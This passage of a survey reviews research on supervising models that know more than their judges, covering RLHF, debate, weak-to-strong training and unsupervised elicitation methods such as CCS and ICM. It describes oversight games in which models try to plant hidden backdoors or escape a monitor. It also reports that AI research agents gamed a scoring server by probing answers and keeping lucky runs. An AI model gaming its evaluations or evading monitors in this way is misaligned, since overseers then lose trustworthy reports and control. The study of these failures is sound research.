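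Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with the full texts, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. Wen replied that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either, though those judges had other help. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups, so their results show that the original figures are an unreliable guide to ordinary RLHF, but not how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

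Neither version tests Cotra's case. In the original runs, the answering model usually could not have known the right answer, so there was little to draw out and it could earn a reward only by sounding convincing. In the repaired run, the reward model could check the text. A test of the health example would need an answering model that has the full text and a judge who does not. If RLHF still raised accuracy in that setup, including in larger models, that would be good evidence that it can draw out knowledge the judge lacks.

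### Training on cases that people can judge

Developers could also collect feedback only where people judge well and hope the training carries over to harder cases. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using reward models from the LLaMA family with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one kind of task and tested it on another, using 69 such pairs.

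When the two tasks were simply very different, the reward models did well. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programs picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One trained on easy pattern puzzles scored 75% on much harder ones. This group of task pairs includes all those that go from easy tasks to hard ones. On average, results on the group improved with model size, and they improved faster than those of models without the training.

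Clymer and colleagues also built pairs to find out what the reward models had learned. In one test, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward model tended to favour answers that would earn the money. It also preferred helpful, accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and shared common human misconceptions. It seemed to have learned to favour what a typical person on the internet might write, which usually gives the same result as following instructions. On these pairs, larger models did no better on average, and their mistakes matched those of the untrained model more often.

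A model can therefore perform better on hard versions of a task while following the wrong rule. This fits the argument about the human simulator, since both rules matched the training data and larger models were not more likely to follow the intended one. However, the largest model was only ten times the size of the smallest, and people could judge every task in the study.

A recent proposal, *evaluation-conditioned training*, is to tell the model how good the feedback is. Each training example comes with a description of the evaluator's traits, such as how easily a user's opinion sways them. After training, developers describe an ideal evaluator to the model and hope it will answer as that evaluator would want. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports two small experiments.

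Of the two experiments, the arithmetic one is closer to elicitation. A 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the training partly rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. With ordinary training, it accepted 47.9% of the wrong sums. When it was trained with accurate descriptions of the evaluator and then given a description of a strict one, it accepted 21.6%. A model of this size can presumably add single digits, so the method seems to have brought out an ability that the reward discouraged the model from using. But in three of the nine runs, the method failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

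In the other experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on articles with a political slant and then asked it for unbiased ones. After training with the descriptions, 64.8% of its answers were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without them. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method recovered only part of the loss. Neither experiment compared models of different sizes. The method also requires trainers to know where their own feedback is poor, and people who know little about illness may not know which of their judgements to distrust.

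### Helping the judge

Sandwiching, Cotra's practical plan, tests whether help can make up for the judge's lack of knowledge. Bowman and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, tried a simple form of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions after talking to a chat model they knew was unreliable. They did better than both the model alone and people without it. The experiment involved no training, so it tested only whether non-experts could get good answers out of the model.

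Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. Participants may have done well mostly by answering what they knew and copying the model on everything else. On factual knowledge questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

That strategy becomes less useful as models improve. A non-expert who adds only her own knowledge will contribute almost nothing once the model correctly answers nearly all the questions she can. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and copies the model on the other 70. If the model is right 70% of the time on both groups, the pair gets 79 right, nine more than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, the pair gets 96 or 97, an advantage of one or two.

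In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most participants could not answer from their own knowledge. GPT-4 got 75% of them right, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. Half of the 192 participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong. Guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research did not help overall.

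This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. People and AI systems working together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better.

Written critiques are another way to help human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that a human writer had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out.

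In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a story that the judge could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. The researchers also tested a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Stronger advisers made the judges less accurate. A more capable model can therefore make the same judge more or less accurate, depending on whether an equally capable model argues against it.

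Debate helped less when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested it on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every kind of task, but it clearly beat having the judge answer alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed. Khan's judges could also rely on quotations that a program had checked against the story, but in a debate about a diagnosis there may be no such text to quote.

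Recchia and colleagues point to a harder comparison, with an AI adviser that argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Neither their methods nor Kenton's reliably beat that. If a model is usually right and argues for its best answer, a judge can do well by agreeing with it, so the real test of a method for helping judges is whether they notice when the model is wrong.

### How success changes with the gap in ability

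Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn this into numbers. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, who supervises, and a *Houdini*, who tries to get past the Guard, and they rate both as chess players are rated. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

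Equal players each win half the time. A Guard who is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

These ratings are for one game and don't necessarily rise as fast as general ability, which the researchers took from a public ranking of chatbots. The researchers assume that, as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once further ability brings no benefit. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

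Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a deliberate flaw in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story.

More capable Guards did better in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and gained more from extra ability than Houdinis did. In Debate and Wargames, the Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, however, attackers gained more than reviewers. The stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

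A supervisor far behind the model it oversees could work through intermediate models. People would first have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. But every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give only 64%. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and the resulting chance of success when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability:

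| Game | Chance of success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of success generally fall as the gap widens. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The figures also depend on the assumptions that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that each step is independent of the others.

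These games describe a harsher situation than Cotra's. The researchers told the Houdinis to defeat the Guard, whereas GPT-3 gave poor advice because it was imitating people who give poor advice. A supervisor who would miss nine in ten deliberate backdoors might still get a lot of good code from a model that isn't trying to plant any. The direction of the result still carries over, though. A supervisor whose ability stays fixed becomes less reliable as the model improves, even in games where extra ability helps supervisors more than it helps their opponents.

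### When a successor fails its tests

A company may also train a successor on human feedback and find that it fails its safety tests. For example, the model might not reliably stay within the scope of its instructions, and the company might decide not to release it.

The decision would show that the training had not made the model dependable enough for the company, but not that RLHF had stopped working at that size. The successor would probably differ from earlier models in several ways at once, and separating the causes would require comparing it with models trained on different feedback or smaller models trained on the same feedback. The model would also have failed by exceeding its instructions, which a model can do while using all its abilities, so such tests would provide little evidence about whether human feedback still draws out hidden knowledge.

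## Can weak labels, or no labels, bring out what a stronger model knows?

Training on human feedback works less well when the judges know less than the model, and helping the judges has only partly solved this. But a model that has read medical textbooks may not need labels to learn medicine, only to learn that its trainers want correct diagnoses, and labels with many mistakes might still be enough for that. Some researchers have used no labels at all and instead searched for answers that fit together according to the model itself.

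### A small model in place of the human supervisor

In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, a larger model, the *student*, trains on labels from a small model, the supervisor, which stands in for the human. The researchers made each supervisor by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels. The PGR is the share of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. All the models were base models with the same general design and training data as GPT-4, so the researchers could vary size without changing the training text. The largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

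Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. How much of the gap they closed, and whether larger students closed more of it, depended on the task.

The most encouraging results came from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, which the researchers turned into two-way choices. The PGR exceeded 20% even when the student had used vastly more compute than its supervisor. It rose with the size of the student and often exceeded 50% for the largest students. Because the labels cost no more, the method scaled in the full sense on these tasks.

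In chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best first move, the trend was the opposite. For any given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew, so the same labels brought out a smaller part of the larger models' greater chess ability. The PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors.

The results were worst on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the student had to predict which of two answers people preferred. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when it was not much larger than its supervisor. This setting is the closest of the three to how developers use human judgements, so its result should be given extra weight. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass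 people. However, they measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy against them.

### Letting the student disagree

Training a student to match flawed labels also trains it to reproduce the flaws. With unlimited data, a student able to copy its supervisor perfectly would end up with a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modelling, where the accuracy of a student much larger than its supervisor often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, but identifying that point requires the correct labels.

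Their main remedy was an *auxiliary confidence loss*. A loss is the quantity that training is designed to reduce. This one penalises the student for departing from the supervisor's label but also rewards it for committing to its own prediction. Suppose the student gives a statement a 90% chance of being true and the supervisor has labelled it false. Ordinary training pushes the student towards "false", but the added term pushes it back towards "true", so the student can keep a confident prediction.

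The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, presumably because their own predictions were less reliable. The researchers checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, though such labels would be unavailable in the situation they were imitating. But they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process, so the gain on the largest student is unlikely to come from tuning the method to that model.

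None of their methods worked in all three settings. *Bootstrapping*, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, helped in chess. It resembles the chains of supervisors that Engels and colleagues modelled. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising as the final student grew, whereas without them it had levelled off. This makes sense because PGR in chess was high when the gap between supervisor and student was small, and low when it was wide. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks, and it did not help at all in reward modelling.

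In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues improved results somewhat by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 points to the PGR, which reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the ideal moment. However, people or stronger models had written some of those answers, so the student may have learned from the text part of what it was supposed to find on its own.

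Another experiment found that fine-tuning a student on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from its internal activity, even where its own output was still wrong. The researchers used a *probe*, a simple formula that reads an answer from that activity without changing the model. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time, while full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. A team would still need correct labels for the probe, but perhaps fewer.

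Some of the success on language tasks may reflect how easy the relevant abilities are to elicit. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many such examples. If a model needs that little help, recovering half of the gap from thousands of flawed labels is less impressive.

### Why a student can outdo its teacher

It may seem odd that a student trained only to agree with its teacher should end up more accurate. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions it must. They consider tasks where the answer is a number, and measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of answers. The difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels is the *misfit*. Their theorem gives

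student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to copy it.

For example, suppose three patients will take 1, 2 and 2 weeks to recover, and the teacher guesses 4, 3 and 4 weeks. The student has already learned from pretraining that the second and third illnesses are equally serious and twice as serious as the first, so its predictions must be in the proportion 1 : 2 : 2. It has to learn from the teacher how many weeks go with each degree of seriousness. The closest it can get to the teacher's guesses is 2, 4 and 4.

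| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Teacher | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.67 from the truth |
| Student | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.67 from the teacher, 3.00 from the truth |

The student's error is 4.67 − 1.67 = 3.00. The student dropped the part of the teacher's error that conflicted with its own knowledge, which was the guess that the mildest illness would last as long as one of the serious ones. But it learned the teacher's general pessimism, which was consistent with that knowledge. If the teacher had guessed 2, 4 and 4, the student would have copied every number, and the misfit and the gain would both have been zero.

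The proof treats each possible set of answers as a point, and the average squared difference between two sets as the squared distance between their points. The student ends up at the point closest to the teacher among those it can reach. If the truth is also within its reach, the lines from the student to the truth and to the teacher must form an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from student to truth plus the squared distance from student to teacher.

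The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The student can represent the truth exactly.
- It finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels.
- The set of functions it can learn is *convex*, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set.

Convexity holds if training adjusts only the last layer, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network, as most fine-tuning does. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for a student that can only approximate the truth and trains on a limited number of labels. This version has extra error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows. In their experiments with artificial and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

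This is useful because a team can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers. It could compare a medical model's predictions with the novices' labels it was trained on, and the difference would give a lower bound on the improvement. But this assumes that the student can learn the correct answers. A student that can't do the task may also disagree with its teacher, and the team couldn't tell that disagreement from improvement.

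The theorem also suggests how larger students could start to do worse. If a more capable student can represent both the truth and the teacher's mistakes, it can fit the labels exactly. The misfit then disappears, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the student improves on the teacher. Such a student resembles the human simulator in the ARC report, because it reproduces its supervisor's mistakes.

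### Where the small model is a poor stand-in

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. But the researchers don't conclude from this that imitation won't be a problem, because a small model's errors may be unusually hard to imitate. A large language model trains on text that people wrote, which encourages it to learn people's errors far more than GPT-2's. A student supervised by people might therefore learn to predict what a person would say much more easily than the students in these experiments learned to imitate their supervisors.

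Their students had another advantage, since their training text already contained examples of people doing many of the test tasks. The researchers tried to remove this advantage in an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were models that had learned from images without labels. The students clearly surpassed AlexNet, although its labels were the first classification labels they had seen. This supports the idea that weak labels can bring out an ability that the training data never demonstrated. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so the experiment does not test whether weak labels can bring out knowledge that people lack.

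One check they suggest is to have third-graders supervise the strongest available models and see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors.

### Better teachers

Later work has concentrated on getting better labels from weak models. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains several small models in turn on easy questions with known answers, and each new one's training focuses on the tokens that earlier models got wrong. The small models then answer harder questions together, and a larger model trains on those answers. This resembles Cotra's situation in one respect, because people can often answer easy questions correctly when they can't answer hard ones.

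Each small model gets a vote that depends on its error rate e and the error rate e₀ of the model before this training:

vote = log((1 − e) / e) + log(e₀ / (1 − e₀))

If the untrained model gets 60% of tokens wrong, the vote of a model that gets 50% wrong has a weight of about 0.4, and the vote of one that gets 40% wrong has a weight of about 0.8. A model no better than the untrained one has no vote. With this procedure, the teachers improved by up to 4% on questions like those they had trained on and up to 6% on harder questions from another dataset. The students improved by up to 3.2% on the first kind of question and up to 2.3% on the harder ones. These best-case results suggest that students gain only part of their teachers' improvement on hard questions.

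*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses two versions of one small model, from before and after it was trained on preferences. The later version writes answers for the student to learn from, favouring words that the preference training made more likely. Suppose it gives one word a 30% chance, the same as before that training, and another a 25% chance, up from 5%. The method can favour the second word, even though the first is more likely, on the grounds that the increase reflects what the training was meant to teach. The student trains on these answers, then trains again to prefer them to its own.

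The method raised the students' scores on two tests of following instructions by about 16.5% on average. The baseline was the same models before the extra training, so this figure isn't a PGR and doesn't show how much ability remained unused. The method also beat ordinary preference training when a small model served as its own teacher, which suggests that part of the gain comes from cleaner training answers rather than from pairing a strong student with a weak teacher.

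The main experiments used teachers with 3 billion parameters and students with 7 or 8 billion. Burns and colleagues found that results at such narrow gaps in size can mislead in either direction, because widening the gap reduced the PGR in chess, while the confidence loss helped only when the gap was wide. A technique that improves a teacher by a few points may help a lot or hardly at all when the student is a thousand times larger.

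### Answers that do not contradict each other

All these methods need a teacher. In 2022 Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong work, and three co-authors proposed one that doesn't, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that a model's knowledge of what is true should obey logical rules, such as that the negation of a true statement is false. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that follows these rules.

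For each question, the researchers give the model two versions of the text, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe turns the model's internal activity on each version into a probability that the version is true. Call these p₊ and p₋. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the following loss, averaged over many questions:

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could answer 0.5 every time, so the right-hand term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers. The researchers also subtract the average activity for "Yes" endings and for "No" endings separately, because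 the probe could otherwise reach zero loss just by detecting which word came last.

On ten language datasets, CCS did better than asking the model directly. But the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so someone must decide that afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues made a more serious objection in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). A statement and its negation can differ in ways other than truth. Suppose that each prompt gives the opinion of a character called Alice. If Alice thinks the answer is yes, the "Yes" version agrees with her and the "No" version does not. A probe that detects agreement with Alice can output 1 for the version that agrees and 0 for the other, so its loss is exactly zero even if Alice is always wrong. In their experiments, CCS sometimes found a character's opinion, or the presence of irrelevant extra words, instead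 of the truth.

CCS therefore searches for whatever yes-or-no feature stands out most in a model's activity. In a set of medical questions, that feature might be whether an answer is correct or whether a remedy is popular, and the loss favours neither. The argument doesn't establish whether truth stands out more than competing features in larger models, so it doesn't show whether scale makes this problem better or worse.

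*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) tested such methods on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The researchers therefore knew, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password-locked models, that each model could do the task even when its output was wrong. Simple probes of the models' middle layers could often recover the correct answer when Bob appeared, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth separately from its output. But the best probes were trained on correct labels for easier questions, so the result supports starting from cases that people understand more than it supports doing without labels.

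### Labels that predict one another

A later method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for coherence across a whole set of answers (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*).

ICM starts with unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can guess each label from all the others. If the labels follow a concept the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, the others make each one easy to guess. The score for a set of labels is

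score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given its claim and all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose there are three claims, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other two. The logarithms add up to −0.32. If reversing one label makes the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the sum drops to −2.63, so the search prefers the original set. The count of contradictions rules out cheap solutions such as labelling everything "true", which would also be very predictable. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, for example.

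There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM begins with about eight claims labelled at random and then repeats a few steps:

1. Pick a claim, usually a new one but sometimes one that already has a label.
2. Have the model label it in the light of the other labels.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the overall score has gone up. If it has gone down, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

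Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The table shows the accuracy of Meta's Llama base models after fine-tuning on different labels, with the best CCS probe for comparison. The GSM8K task here is to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers.

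| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also found a task that the model could do better than human annotators. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it had to pick the one by the man. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time with ICM, the same as with correct labels. Prompting it with the annotators' labels left much of that ability unused. The skill isn't useful in itself, but the test has the structure Cotra asked for, because people who were bad at the task got the model to do it about as well as it could without contributing any judgements of their own.

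ICM can't convey an arbitrary preference to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked for labels saying which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. They describe such a concept as not *salient* to the model. This limitation matters less for health advice, since "correct diagnosis" is surely a more natural idea than "mentions the sun". But a hospital's particular rules about when to refer a patient might be no more salient than the preference for sun poems.

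### Unsupervised labels on larger models

On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works better with more capable models.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues' results on Anthropic's commercial models are less simple. In an earlier version of their paper, they used ICM to train a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

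The later version used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two assistants were now equal on average. The unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. For reward models trained on 5,000 examples, ICM's average score rose from 0.69 on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.79 on Claude 4 Sonnet, but it went from slightly ahead of human labels to behind them.

ICM therefore scaled in the weakest sense, because it gave higher scores on the better model, but it did less well there relative to human labels. Wen and colleagues prefer the explanation that good labels can teach a model something new, whereas ICM can only use what the model already knows. Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels scored 0.66 on two especially hard parts of the test, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance. If this explanation is right, the human-supervised score overestimates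 what the model already knew, and ICM may still have recovered most of that knowledge. The experiment doesn't separate what the labels taught from what they elicited, so it is hard to say whether ICM recovered a smaller share on the better model. The two Claude models also differ in more than size.

### How much of the result is the method?

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, which shares a co-author with ICM, analyzes ICM's components and finds that much simpler procedures do nearly as well. Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the performance gap between asking directly and giving the model many correct examples. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so those examples can only have shown the model the kind of task and how to reply. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples and removing contradictions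 closed most of the remaining gap. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a related approach called joint inference and reports that it often matches methods that use correct labels.

The group also found faults that affect the original figures. The prompts ended in an unnecessary space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number, and this made the model's unaided answers look worse than they should have. On TruthfulQA, the rule for spotting contradictions relied on the correct labels. It required all the false answers to a question to share one label, so if the model could tell that one was absurd, the rule led it to the correct label for the others. The comparison between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters used this dataset, which weakens the evidence that ICM improves with model size.

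The group ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed, but could not reproduce the results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A team without correct answers to check against would not have known when to stop. On the larger training sets, where correct labels did better, most of the label-free methods did not improve and some fell almost to chance.

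In all these tests, about half of the claims were true, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature of the data stood out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these convenient conditions one at a time. They tested CCS and several other methods, including the procedure that feeds predictions back as examples, which they used as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM. They also tested whether a probe trained on an easy task with known answers, judging which of two numbers is larger, would work on harder tasks.

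To test whether a competing feature could distract the methods from truth, the researchers added a character to the math problems who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the drop seemed to depend on how much a feature stood out to the model. The effect was stronger with real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

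One test of unbalanced data used sequences of computer commands, a few of them malicious. It measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The imbalance didn't affect the probe trained on comparing numbers, because it never used those examples. It scored 0.67 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.87 on one with 70 billion. This is a single task and two models, but here a few correct labels on a trivial task worked better on the larger model.

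The last test mixed the mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the opinions, but every label-free or easy-to-hard method gave nearly as much confidence on the opinions as on the mathematics. Averaging many probes, or combining CCS with labels from the easy task, helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

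Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. ICM might do better than the substitute they used, but its objective gives little reason to expect that. A widely held medical mistake is consistent with itself, and anyone who knows what most people believe can predict one such belief from the others. A set of labels that followed popular belief could therefore score as well as one that followed the truth. Checking the labels against physicians' answers would expose the error, but only for illnesses that physicians understand.

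## What happened when methods tuned on one model were moved to another?

When researchers moved several elicitation methods to a different model, some worked about as well as before and others had no measurable effect. Researchers usually develop a method on an available model and keep whatever raises that model's score, so the method may depend on something peculiar to that model. Testing it on another model can reveal this dependence, which a good score on the original model won't show.

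### A search by automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described a search, carried out mostly by AI agents, for better ways to train a strong student on a weak teacher's labels. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chat answers people preferred. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, each starting from a different, vague direction. They had no correct labels, but a server returned the PGR of any set of predictions they submitted.

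Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked, so in effect they were tuning on the test. Some also cheated by changing one prediction at a time to learn the correct answer from the change in score, or by training many copies of a model and keeping the one that scored best by chance. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

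Several of the successful methods used information from the student itself about which labels were correct. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to look for a truth direction inside the student, and gave more weight to examples where this direction agreed with the teacher's label. It then tried small random changes to the student and adjusted the student towards those that made its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the two options. A simpler method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained first on the labels the teacher was most confident about and didn't need the student's own predictions.

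The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods to judging solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. This second method relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code.

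These results are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not tuned the methods on either task. But the teacher and student stayed the same.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers did change the model in one further trial, which used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own training system and a set of human preferences about helpfulness. The method came from the same search, where it had reached a PGR of 0.78. It corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them:

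1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders. The difference between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" is its *margin*, which shows how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, taking into account the teacher's confidence, the student's margin and whether the two agree.
3. Combine the student's preference with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule to get a corrected probability, the *posterior label*.
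4. Train the student on these labels, use its improved predictions to correct them again, and repeat.

A student with weak preferences leaves most of the teacher's mistakes in place, as an invented example shows. Suppose the teacher prefers B and is right about such examples 60% of the time, so its label favours B by odds of 1.5 to 1. If the student gives A an 80% chance, its odds are 4 to 1 for A. Dividing 4 by 1.5 leaves odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the corrected label gives A a 73% chance. But if the student gives A only a 52% chance, the corrected label still favours B, at 58%.

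On Claude Sonnet 4, the best version of the method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's margins were too weak to usefully correct the labels. They suspect that they elicited its preferences badly, not that they reached a fundamental limit. They had asked it to choose with a single token, A or B, and had not tried letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each complete answer.

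Their suspicion is plausible. Internal coherence maximization also starts from a model's own judgement, but it conditions each label on many others, and it had produced useful preference labels from the same Claude model. That result came from different data, so it doesn't settle the matter. Repeating the trial with the model reasoning before it chooses would test the suspicion directly. If the margins grew and the gain appeared, Claude Sonnet 4 had usable preferences all along, and the problem was how the method elicited them.

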